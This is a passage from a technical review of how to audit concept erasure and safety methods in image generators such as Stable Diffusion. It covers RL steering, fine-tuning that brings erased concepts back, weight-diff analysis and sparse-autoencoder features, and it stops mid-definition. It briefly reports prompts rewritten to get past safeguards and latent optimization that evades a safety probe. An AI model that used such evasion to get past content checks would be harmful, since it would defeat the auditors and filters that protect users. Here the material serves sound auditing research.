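*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to fine-tune the generator's own weights. For each prompt the model draws several pictures, and each picture's reward $r_k$ is converted to an advantage $A_k=(r_k-\bar r)/\sigma$, where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training then favours the denoising steps that produced above-average pictures. The reward measures how well a picture fits its prompt in the embedding space of a CLIP-style model. If the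 prompt is unsafe, its embedding is first shifted towards descriptions of safe content, so a clothed figure can score higher than a nude one even when the prompt asked for nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9 to 18.07 percent and nudity detections from 646 to 15. The model also became slightly better at drawing the combinations of objects that prompts describe.

### Scoring pictures before they are finished

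Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small separate network to steer the generator, taking part of the reward from inside the generation process. The generator's weights stay frozen, so strictly speaking it isn't fine-tuned.

At every step, the denoiser's noise prediction implies a guess at the finished latent, which comes from solving the noising formula for $z_0$:

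$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Han and Lee decode this guess into a picture and run two detectors on it, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. Repeating this during training is slow, so they train a probe, a small convolutional network, to predict the detectors' combined score directly from $\hat z_0$ and the step number.

The steering network receives the probe's score and some summary statistics of the latent, and outputs a number $a$ between 0 and 1. The program then replaces the noise prediction $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon-\kappa a d$, where $\kappa$ is a constant and $d$ is the part of the prompt's influence that points the same way as the influence of an unsafe prompt. Training rewards interventions that lower the probe's score, with penalties for strong interventions and for straying from the original path. It also gives the finished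 picture a reward, which is higher if the picture looks good and matches the prompt, and lower if the full detectors find unsafe content.

Han and Lee tested the method on 647 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests, and on versions of them that attack programs had rewritten to get past safeguards. The table shows the share of pictures that the two detectors flagged as unsafe.

| Safeguard | SD 1.5, ordinary prompts | SD 1.5, rewritten | SD 3, ordinary prompts | SD 3, rewritten |
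|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 49% | 44% | 52% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| SAFREE (no training) | 21% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| UCE | 23% | 30% | – | – |
| Han and Lee | 21% | 17% | 23% | 19% |

The learned steering only matches SAFREE on ordinary prompts, but it does better on rewritten prompts and in image quality. Its FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 15.76, compared with 17.12 for SAFREE and 14.43 with no safeguard.

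### Is the probe still evidence?

The detectors that produced these figures also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting the detectors' errors. Han and Lee checked this with Q16, a classifier not used in training. The share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures that Q16 classified as unsafe fell from 43 to 20 percent on ordinary prompts and from 51 to 18 percent on rewritten ones, so the pictures do seem to be safer.

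Han and Lee partly test whether an auditor could rely on the probe. On steered runs, the probability that the probe scores an unsafe case above a safe one fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the share of unsafe cases it missed rose from 4 to 6 percent. When an attacker optimized the latent against both the probe and the steering network, the share missed reached 17 percent. But the test relies on the two detectors used to train the probe to define which cases are unsafe, so it can't reveal kinds of unsafe content that the probe and both detectors miss.

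An auditor also learns less from a low probe score as steering fixes more unsafe pictures, even though the probe is no less accurate. Suppose 1,000 prompts lead to 410 unsafe pictures and the probe misses 4 percent of them, about 16. If steering fixes 200 of the pictures the probe catches, the 16 missed pictures make up nearly 8 percent of the remaining 210. If steering fixed every picture the probe catches, the probe would miss all the unsafe pictures left.

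Han and Lee's steering network controls one number per intervention, which leaves few ways to lower the probe's score without removing nudity. Fine-tuning a whole denoiser against the same probe would leave many more, including representing nudity in a form the probe doesn't detect. These experiments don't test that possibility. The same worry applies to any sparse autoencoder feature that a developer penalizes during training. A low score on such a probe or feature mostly confirms that the training reached its target. For independent evidence, an auditor needs detectors that use other labels and that the developer never trained against.

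### Concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

People who download a public model often train it further, for example to add a character or a drawing style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects earlier erasures. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model on images from the same domain as the erased concepts, but without those concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The figures show how often a classifier still found the erased content before and after this fine-tuning.

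| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Violence, hate, self-harm and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
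| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Some starting rates, such as SalUn's on objects, are so high that there was little erasure to undo. The celebrity results for ESD, EraseDiff and SHS are much harder to dismiss. A model can't learn one actor's face from pictures of other people, so the faces must have survived in the edited weights.

Further training hardly changes UCE models, but a stable edit can still suppress a concept without deleting it. As reported earlier, UCE models produced erased concepts in 71.2 percent of pictures when given a learned embedding. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because it maps the erased name directly to something more general, such as "a person". Training on other faces is unlikely to change that mapping.

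After fine-tuning, erased content also appeared in response to prompts that didn't mention it. For example, a model from which automobiles had been erased could generate one when prompted for an airplane. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one of the object tests.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a linear denoiser that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. They treat a concept as a set of directions $C$, and count it as erased when $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ projects onto those directions. They then show that later training pushes the weights back into $C$ if its gradients overlap with $C$ at all. In this model one can also calculate the push directly. The gradient of the squared error is $2(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I)$, with $\Sigma_t$ the second-moment matrix of the noisy training images. For an erased concept, its projection onto $C$ is

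$$-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P_C.$$

This doesn't depend on what the training images show, because the noise fills every direction and so forces the denoiser to relearn how to handle $C$. That may be part of why harmless data disturbs an edit, but it doesn't explain why the old concept comes back. If the new images contain nothing in $C$, a fully trained linear denoiser treats everything there as noise and removes it.

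Later work confirms the effect. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from image generators, then used DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model a particular subject from a few photographs, to add a dog. The recovery rate for guns rose from 2 to 24 percent in the model erased with ESD and from 8 to 10 percent in the one erased with UCE. A search for adversarial prompts also succeeded more often on both models after the dog training, and its success rate on the UCE model rose from 36 to 48 percent.

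Li and colleagues propose a more durable method, SHACE, which leaves 30 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) unchanged during erasure. These are the heads that ordinary fine-tuning alters least. After the dog training, guns returned in 6 percent of cases, against 34 percent when no heads were protected. But protecting 30 randomly chosen heads gave 4 percent, so leaving some heads unchanged may matter more than which ones. Choosing the heads carefully did improve resistance to adversarial prompts, though most of that improvement was already present before the dog training. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) adds a hardening step after erasure, which stopped styles from returning but only delayed the return of objects.

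### Relearning from pictures of the concept

Current methods offer no general protection against training directly on the erased concept, as Li and colleagues concede about their own method. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested ESD and UCE against two forms of this training. They used DreamBooth with pictures of the erased concept, and ESD's own training objective with the direction of guidance reversed. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the concept, averaged over ten objects.

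| Method | Original model | Edited model | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

(For UCE after reversed ESD, Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.03 percent, but their ten object scores average 48.8.)

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods leave the concepts largely intact. The DreamBooth results can't show this, because the training pictures contain the concept. Some of the scores also look more like new learning than restoration. Training on Rembrandt's style after ESD raised the style's similarity score to 0.870, compared with 0.186 for the original model. But training on golf balls after UCE lowered the share of pictures with recognizable golf balls from 68.5 percent to 15 percent.

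The reversed-ESD test would be better evidence if the training target came from the edited model itself, since the test would then amplify whatever trace of the concept remained. Liu and Zhang describe the test as using signals within the edited model, but their formula uses different symbols for the edited model and the model that produces the target. The second symbol could mean the original model, in which case the edited model may have relearned the concept from it.

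### Why relearning speed needs a baseline

The speed of relearning might still help distinguish knowledge the model kept from knowledge it gained in the new training. A few photographs of a church contain little information about how churches look from other angles or in other weather. If a model draws varied churches after very little training, it probably already had most of what it needed. Liu and Zhang report that relearning took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD.

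That is fast, but DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they have never seen, such as a user's own dog, and it does that quickly too. The timed concept, the cassette player, was also an unlucky choice because the original model drew it recognizably in only 6.75 percent of pictures.

The missing comparison, as with TINA+, is a model trained without the concept. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, call this a retrain model. If $N_0$ is the training such a model needs to reach a chosen recovery rate and $N_e$ is what the edited model needs, the saving is

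$$1-\frac{N_e}{N_0}.$$

A saving near zero means the edited model learns the concept no faster than a model that starts without it. A saving of 0.8 would be good evidence that much of the concept had survived the edit. Liu and Zhang report no baseline from a model that starts without the concept.

Work on image classifiers shows that a test can mislead without a retrained model for comparison. In *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a test for traces of removed training images flagged 10 percent of them in all ten runs of a retrained model that had never seen any of them. Tests that try to restore an erased class have a similar problem, because classifiers retrained without the class can sometimes restore it too.

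Little or no reduction in the training needed to relearn a concept is harder to interpret. Erasure that damages the model generally may slow all learning, including relearning. Some methods are designed to resist relearning, such as the one in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), which simulates later fine-tuning during erasure. A model trained this way could retain most of what it needs to draw a concept and still relearn it slowly.

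Harmless fine-tuning largely avoids the baseline problem because the new images don't show the erased concept. The celebrity results are therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than Liu and Zhang's, even though both studies report large recoveries.

### Finding out what a developer erased

All these tests assume that the auditor knows which concept to look for. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights can reveal which concept was erased. Its method, TRACER, needs the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate words that includes the erased concepts. It works without information about the erasure method and without generating images.

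For each changed matrix, TRACER computes the difference $\Delta W=W_{\text{edited}}-W_{\text{original}}$. If a word reaches that layer as the vector $x$, the edit has changed the layer's output by $\Delta Wx$, whose squared length is

$$x^T\Delta W^T\Delta W\,x.$$

This should be large for an erased word and small for words the edit was meant to preserve. TRACER can first reduce the components that many words share, since these would raise all their scores together. It then picks the word that accounts for most of the change, discounts that word's contribution, and repeats. The list ends when how far the best remaining word stands out drops sharply.

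Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on twelve erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and several more for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, with 1,000 object names as candidates. An answer counted as correct only if it named every erased object and nothing else. TRACER's answers were all correct in all but three settings, where 94 percent were correct. Comparing images from the two models worked much less well. After ESD had erased five objects, image comparison found 16.2 percent of them, even when given the number of erased objects, while TRACER found them all.

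An auditor could use this method to check a developer's list of erased concepts against the weights, or to choose targets for recovery tests when there is no list. The result shows what the developer tried to erase, but doesn't show whether the erasure worked. The method always returns at least one concept, and the tests cover only models with erased concepts. Its behaviour on models fine-tuned for other purposes is unknown, so an auditor should try it on a few of those before treating its results as evidence.

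The same ability is a problem for privacy. A developer might erase the faces of people who asked for removal, and anyone with both sets of weights could then try to recover their names. The original model may be able to draw thousands of people, but its weights alone don't show which of them asked to be left out. Deng and colleagues cite this risk as a motivation but left faces out of their tests, because the erasure methods they tried on faces also damaged other content. TRACER's ability to identify people is therefore still untested.

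## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find in image generators

Comparing weights, as TRACER does, can show which concept a developer tried to erase. But an auditor has to look at the edited model's activations to find out whether it still represents that concept while generating an image, and activations are hard to read directly. One much-studied layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 1,280 numbers at each position of a 16-by-16 grid. Any one of these numbers may be high for several unrelated things, because a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers at a position. It represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern across all 1,280 numbers. These directions overlap, but this causes little trouble as long as only a few concepts are present at the same position.

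A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and expresses each activation as a sum of a few. A feature is one direction in the dictionary, together with how strongly it is active.

### Training an SAE on a generator

The first choice is which layer to train the autoencoder on. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They switched off each of its 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and chose the four whose removal changed the pictures most. Each block adds an update to the activation passing through it, and they trained on that update alone so that the features would describe what the block contributes. Generating pictures for 1.5 million captions gave them 384 million training vectors per block.

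In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on activations from all 50 denoising steps of an ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used one block for objects and another for styles, again chosen by removing blocks and checking what damage this caused. Each position at each step was a separate training example, with no record of its location in the image. They kept the activations from the run with the prompt and discarded those from the empty-prompt run. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes the same approach for Stable Diffusion 1.4, collecting a block's updates over many steps.

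Let $x$ be the activation at one position. The encoder and decoder in SAeUron are

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a value for every feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, so the decoder adds up the few that survive, each multiplied by its value. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is also learned. Training minimizes

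$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, with a small weight $\alpha$, gives features that have stopped being active a chance to become useful again. SAeUron's dictionary has 20,480 features, of which on average 32 are active at a position. During training the limit applies to a whole batch, so detailed parts of a picture can use more features than plain backgrounds.

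A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: fur $(1,0)$, grass $(0,1)$ and dog's ear $(0.6,0.8)$. There is no offset, and the encoder uses the same three directions. For the activation $(3,5)$, it computes 3 for fur, 5 for grass and $0.6\times3+0.8\times5=5.8$ for the ear. With $k=1$, the encoder keeps only the ear value, and the decoder returns $5.8\times(0.6,0.8)=(3.48,4.64)$. The squared error is 0.36, about 1 percent of the activation's squared length of 34.

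Fur at 3 plus grass at 5 would reproduce the activation exactly, but that takes two active features. The same two numbers can therefore mean an ear or some fur on grass, and the dictionary and $k$ determine which description comes out. (With $k=2$ this simple encoder would keep the ear and the grass and overshoot to $(3.48,9.64)$. Real SAEs learn encoder weights that can differ from the dictionary, which lets them avoid such double counting.)

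Real reconstruction errors are much larger than 1 percent. SAeUron's object SAE leaves 18 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the four SAEs of Surkov and colleagues leave 26 to 41 percent with ten active features. Part of a concept could be in this unexplained variance, where no feature would show it.

### What the features represent, and where

Based on their experiments, Surkov and colleagues propose that the four blocks have different roles. A block in the shrinking half of the U-Net, down.2.1, controls the composition. In the expanding half, up.0.0 adds local details and up.0.1 adds colour, texture and style. The middle block, mid.0, was hard to characterize, and changing its features had little effect.

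The researchers tested this with pairs of pictures generated from the same noise and prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny. They took the features that differed most between the two runs, transferred them from one run to the other, and counted how many came from each block. Changes of colour, material, background and style drew mostly on up.0.1, and the other changes mostly on up.0.0. Features from down.2.1 rarely came up, which surprised the researchers because changing those features by hand had large effects. They call this division between blocks a preliminary hypothesis.

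Individual features are fairly specific. When Surkov and colleagues compared pictures in which the same down.2.1 feature was highly active, the average CLIP similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for single neurons and 0.57 for random pairs of pictures. The researchers had less success predicting when a feature would be active. GPT-4o labeled each feature from example pictures, and the researchers then generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to the label. The feature was active somewhere in only 60 percent of these pictures, compared with 6 percent for unrelated captions. A feature that an auditor picks by its label will therefore probably be inactive in many pictures that seem to fit.

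These features also carry over to settings the SAE was not trained on. SAEs trained on SDXL-Turbo running for one step still explained most of the variance when the model ran for four steps, and when the original Stable Diffusion XL ran for 20. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on FLUX Schnell, a transformer, and used its features to change the model's images.

Cywiński and Deja found that in a model with many steps, some features are active mainly in the first steps and others appear in the middle and later ones. Features for dogs often correspond to parts, such as ears or paws. They also trained a simple classifier to name the object in a picture from 40 feature values, two for each of 20 objects. They took the activations from the empty-prompt run so that the classifier couldn't simply pick up the prompt. The classifier was accurate at most steps. With 40 randomly chosen features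 it did worse, but still far better than guessing. Activations contain so much information about the picture that almost any set of features predicts the object to some degree, so an audit that reports what its chosen features can predict needs to compare them with a matched random set.

The training data limits what an SAE can find. Cywiński and Deja trained one on pictures in 25 artistic styles and used it to suppress those styles and 25 others. It succeeded for 99.8 percent of pictures in the styles it had been trained on and 51 percent in the new ones. Abstract categories are even harder to suppress. An SAE that suppressed nudity very well reduced the overall share of inappropriate pictures only from 46.9 to 44.6 percent, and the share for harassment rose slightly. The researchers suggest that features correspond to visible things, such as blood, and that hate and harassment may not correspond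 to anything visible.

Some SAEs are applied to the text encoder instead. Concept Steerers, a method by Kim and Ghadiyaram, trains one on text embeddings, before the prompt reaches cross-attention. Interpret-then-Deactivate, introduced in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), finds the features specific to a concept and deactivates them. Text features can show that a prompt asks for a concept, but they are of little use for checking methods like ESD and UCE, which don't change the text encoder, so its features are the same before and after the edit. They also can't detect a concept that returns from an empty prompt, as in TINA+.

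### Matching features to a concept

An SAE's features come without names. Cywiński and Deja match them to concepts with an importance score, which compares two sets of activations, $D_c$ from pictures of the concept $c$ and $D_{\neg c}$ from other pictures. Let $\mu_i(D)$ be the average value of feature $i$ over the set $D$ at a given denoising step. The feature's share of all feature activity is

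$$p_i(D)=\frac{\mu_i(D)}{\delta+\sum_j\mu_j(D)},$$

where $\delta$ only prevents division by zero. Its score for the concept at that step is the difference between two shares, $p_i(D_c)-p_i(D_{\neg c})$. A feature that accounts for 3 percent of the activity in dog pictures and 0.5 percent in the others scores 0.025. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores zero, however strong it is. Cywiński and Deja also exclude features that are almost always or never active.

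Nearly all features score close to zero for any given concept, but the number worth using varies a lot. To suppress an object, Cywiński and Deja chose the number of top-scoring features that worked best on validation images. They used one feature for cats, two for dogs, ten for bears, 25 for horses and 30 for trees. A single feature was enough for each style. These numbers were chosen for suppression, so they don't include every feature that responds to a concept.

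Researchers use the term "feature splitting" for this spreading of a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it by comparing SAEs of different sizes. A broad feature $\theta$ in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one, which hardly overlap and together cover the same cases, $\theta\approx\theta_1\cup\dots\cup\theta_r$. For example, a horse feature might split into separate features for heads, legs and manes. An auditor who watches only the head feature could then miss a horse seen from behind.

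The same work describes feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate for some of the narrower cases it should cover. For example, a dog feature might not activate for dalmatians because a dalmatian feature activates instead. In an audit, this would look like a missing concept.

Different concepts can also share a feature. Feature 17704 in SAeUron's dictionary is active on the heads of both cats and dogs, and during the first ten denoising steps the importance score selects it for both animals. Suppressing dogs therefore also damages images of cats, and an auditor can't tell from this feature's activity which animal the model is representing.

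### Training features to fit concepts

Ordinary SAE training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so it doesn't require one feature per concept. *CASL* (2026) keeps this training and then learns a linear mapping from selected features to named concepts, while other methods change the training.

SAEmnesia, which Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEMNESIA*, introduced, uses labels to concentrate each concept in a single feature. It starts from an ordinary SAE, assigns every concept the feature with the highest importance score and then continues training with an extra loss. For the features $i_c$ assigned to the set $T$ of concepts named in the prompt, that loss is

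$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c\in T}-\log\sigma(v_{i_c}),$$

where $v_{i_c}$ is the feature's value before TopK and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is large when an assigned feature is weak although the prompt names its concept. A second term discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features.

The table compares it with SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles. Both methods suppress an object by multiplying its features by a negative number.

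| | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed per object | 1 to 30 | 1 |
| Highest importance score for flowers | 0.0166 | 0.0404 |
| Average multiplier | −21.3 | −6.6 |
| Suppressed object no longer recognized | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| Other objects still recognized | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Styles still recognized | 74.1% | 88.5% |
| Steps at which cats and dogs share their top feature | 10 | 10 |

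(The SAeUron figures are recalculated. Cassano and colleagues found an inconsistency in how SAeUron's public code computed the metrics. The SAeUron paper itself gives 78.8, 95.5 and 95.6 percent for the three recognition results.)

The supervised training concentrates concepts. A classifier that uses only an object's top feature does almost as well as one that uses all the features. Tuning also takes only seven trials per object instead of 210, because there is no number of features to choose. But the last row of the table shows that concentrated concepts can still overlap. One variant of SAEmnesia completely removed the overlap between cats and dogs, but it averaged 79.9 percent on the three recognition measures instead of 91.5. Nudity needed more than one feature. With one, a detector still found 47 exposed body parts over the whole benchmark, and with two it found nine. SAeUron left 18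 and used 205 features.

The labels come from the prompts, and every position in a picture gets the same labels, including the background. The loss therefore also rewards a cat feature for being active on whatever usually surrounds cats. A feature trained this way is partly a concept detector that the researchers built, so it gives auditors weaker evidence of how the generator itself represents concepts than an unsupervised feature does.

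Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, object that one feature per concept is too restrictive for combinations such as "dogs in cartoon style". Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use many features but trains the overall pattern of activity to differ between concepts. For each picture, they average the feature values over all positions, giving more weight to positions where cross-attention links the image to the concept's words. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector $u_i$. The extra loss for picture $i$ is

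$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i^Tu_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(u_i^Tu_k/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other examples of the same concept and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. It pulls examples of one concept together and pushes all others away, including those that share only the object or only the style. Since each batch includes the same picture at a neighbouring denoising step, every example has at least one match. Kim and colleagues also give the encoder an extra layer, because a single matrix has too little freedom to rearrange features in this way. They report clearer clusters than SAeUron's and better suppression, with the largest gains on combinations of a style and an object. The weighting by cross-attention also avoids some of SAEmnesia's labelling problem, since background positions count for less.

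### Why changing features damages pictures

So far the evidence that features match concepts has come largely from suppressing them. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, examined what this does to the activations. SAeUron and SAEmnesia replace the value $z_i$ of a selected feature, wherever it is above its average, with

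$$\gamma_c\,\mu_i(D_c)\,z_i,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a negative multiplier chosen for each concept. In the example with the dog's ear, take an average value of 1 and a multiplier of −20, which is SAeUron's choice for dogs. The feature's value goes from 5.8 to −116. The new activation points away from the ear and is about 20 times as long as the old one.

An SAE of this kind normally has no negative values, so the change doesn't correspond to the absence of an ear, which would be a value of zero. The multiplier is large because weaker changes often fail to remove the object. Feature splitting probably explains part of this. If other features also represent the concept, cancelling it by changing only a few features requires a large multiplier. SAEmnesia's smaller multipliers fit this explanation.

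Cassano and colleagues recorded activations for all 20 objects with and without suppression. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, the SDXL-Turbo SAE and G-SAE, a supervised method that they adapted from language models. Original activations had lengths of around 100, but after suppression some reached 1,000. Even at each method's median multiplier, about half of the lengths fell outside the original distribution for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, and nearly all did for the other two.

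To separate detecting a concept from changing it, they built an alternative that uses the features only to find the object. It marks every position where one of the concept's features is above its average, along with the immediate neighbours, and replaces their activations with ones copied from unmarked positions in the same picture. The denoiser then receives only activations it produced itself.

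The table shows the share of individual activation values that suppression pushed outside the original distribution, and the share of pictures that a vision-language model classified as visibly damaged. Without intervention, the vision-language model classified 1 to 2 percent of pictures as damaged.

| SAE | Values out of range | Damaged, features changed | Damaged, positions replaced | Object gone, features changed | Object gone, positions replaced |
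|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

(For SDXL-Turbo the paper gives the out-of-range share once as 83.7 percent and once as half.)

People found damage in SAEmnesia's pictures more often than the model detected it. In a sample of 150 pictures, a majority of 18 annotators found damage in 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the model had detected it in 39.5 percent. For replaced positions, the annotators found damage in 10 percent and the model detected it in 14 percent. When 26 people compared pairs of pictures, they preferred replacement in 95.5 percent of the cases where they had a preference. They rated both pictures bad in about a fifth of all comparisons.

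These results also cast doubt on earlier successes, since "object gone" only means that a classifier no longer recognizes the object. When SAEmnesia suppressed nudity through one feature, 98 percent of the pictures were damaged, so the low count of exposed body parts may be largely due to the damage. The same problem can make a successful suppression look like a failure. Cywiński and Deja found that prompt attacks on their suppressed objects often counted as successful although the object was still absent. Because the pictures contained nothing recognizable, the classifier's predictions were close to random and sometimes matched the erased object.

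### How good is the detection?

Cassano and colleagues conclude that SAEs detect and locate concepts reliably. They show example masks that start out scattered and tighten around the object as denoising proceeds, and they find that overwriting the marked positions removes the object. This evidence is convincing for three of the four SAEs, but it doesn't show that the masks are complete. Replacement with SAeUron's features removed the object in 85 percent of cases when neighbouring positions were added to the masks, but in only 49 percent without them. Positions where none of the object's selected features is above average can evidently still hold enough of the object to preserve it. With SAEmnesia the figures were 91 and 78 percent, so its masks seem to miss less. Replacement with SAeUron's features cut damage for birds from 98 to 4 percent but barely helped for dogs. The researchers attribute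 such differences between objects to how well the SAE detects each one.

The SDXL-Turbo result is a different kind of failure. Replacement left the pictures clean, but the object stayed in about 86 percent of them. Cassano and colleagues had used the SAE for up.0.1, the block that Surkov and colleagues associate with colour, texture and style. Objects unsurprisingly survive changes there, since earlier blocks have already helped determine them. An auditor who looked for objects only in that block could easily reach the wrong conclusion about them.

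### Reading features and writing them

An audit that only reads features leaves the model's activations unchanged. The auditor can see which features are active, where in the picture and at which step. The simplest use is to compare these readings before and after an edit. A strong reading is useful evidence of a concept if the feature doesn't also respond to something similar.

A weak reading is much harder to interpret than a strong one. The concept may be gone, or it may be in features that the auditor didn't select, in a different block, or in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The edited model could also represent the concept in a new direction that an SAE trained on the original model has no feature for. If the reconstruction error is clearly larger on the edited model than on the original, weak feature activations are little evidence that the concept was removed.

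Reading a feature's activations also can't establish that the denoiser uses the feature. To test that, an auditor has to add or remove the feature's direction and see what changes in the picture. Surkov and colleagues did this with an empty prompt, switching on one down.2.1 feature and leaving out all the others in that block. To make up for the missing features, they multiplied the feature's average active value by $k$, the number of features normally active at a position. The pictures matched the features' labels almost as well as pictures in which the features were naturally active (CLIP similarity 0.19 against 0.21, with 0.12 for random pictures). So adding a feature can produce the content its label describes, even at well above the feature's usual strength. The damage that Cassano and colleagues measured came from large negative multipliers, so it doesn't show that adding a feature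 at a normal value would be harmful. Auditors who add or remove features should still report how many of the changed activations fall outside the model's usual range. If many do, the concept may be missing from a picture only because the test damaged the picture.

Classifier-free guidance can also produce a false negative. If adding a feature changes the noise prediction by $\delta$ in both the prompt run and the empty-prompt run, the change cancels in the difference between the two predictions, and the combined prediction moves only by $\delta$. Adding the feature to the prompt run alone moves it by $\alpha\delta$, or $7.5\delta$ at a guidance scale of 7.5. Surkov and colleagues saw this with a tiger-texture feature in Stable Diffusion XL. Adding it to both runs had no visible effect, even at twice the strength that worked in the prompt run alone. They got the best results by adding it to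 the prompt run and subtracting it from the empty-prompt run, which by the same calculation moves the prediction by $(2\alpha-1)\delta$, or $14\delta$.

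## Comparing internal features before and after an edit

Shi and colleagues compare SAE features before and after an edit in the first half of SAE-Audit, their procedure for testing edited models. (The second half is a restoration test.)

### Prompts in pairs

A picture of a cat on a pavement activates features for paving stones, fur and daylight as well as for cats. To isolate the cat features, Shi and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with a dog. Subtracting the features activated by the dog prompt from those activated by the cat prompt removes most of what the scene contributes. For a painter's style, they use a realist painting of the same subject as the comparison, and for Pikachu they usually use a yellow cartoon bear.

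Each concept has 20 prompt pairs, spread over five kinds of scene, and every pair runs with ten seeds. A case is usable only if the original model draws the concept when the prompt names it and leaves it out for the counterpart prompt. The edited model must also leave it out, since there is little point in looking for hidden traces of a concept that is visible in the image. Across six erasure methods and 13 concepts, the edited model still drew the concept in 21 percent of the 15,600 candidate cases, and 11 of the 78 combinations of method and concept had too few usable cases to continue.

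The next choice is which of the denoiser's 38 readable blocks to examine. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a block's average activation for the cat prompt and for the dog prompt, measured in the original model. Shi and colleagues rank the blocks in two ways:

$$\frac{\|\text{mean}(\delta)\|}{\|\text{std}(\delta)\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\|\text{mean}(\delta)\|}{\text{mean}\,\|\bar h_{\text{dog}}\|},$$

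where $\bar h_{\text{dog}}$ is the average activation for the dog prompt. One ranking favours blocks that respond consistently across scenes and seeds, and the other favours blocks whose response is large compared with their normal activity. Each audit uses the top three blocks from one ranking, and the two rankings never chose the same three. A reading of this kind therefore leaves 35 blocks unexamined.

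For each chosen block, they train an SAE only on the original model's activations, then use it unchanged on both the original and edited models. The edit therefore can't influence the dictionary, and each feature, such as feature 17, is the same direction in both models. They average each feature's value over positions in the image and over ten of the 50 denoising steps.

### Specificity and persistence

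A feature's contrast in one case is its average value for the cat prompt minus its average value for the dog prompt. Write $\mu_N$ for the mean contrast over all cases in the original model, $\sigma_N$ for its standard deviation and $\mu_E$ for the mean contrast in the edited model. SAE-Audit gives each feature two scores:

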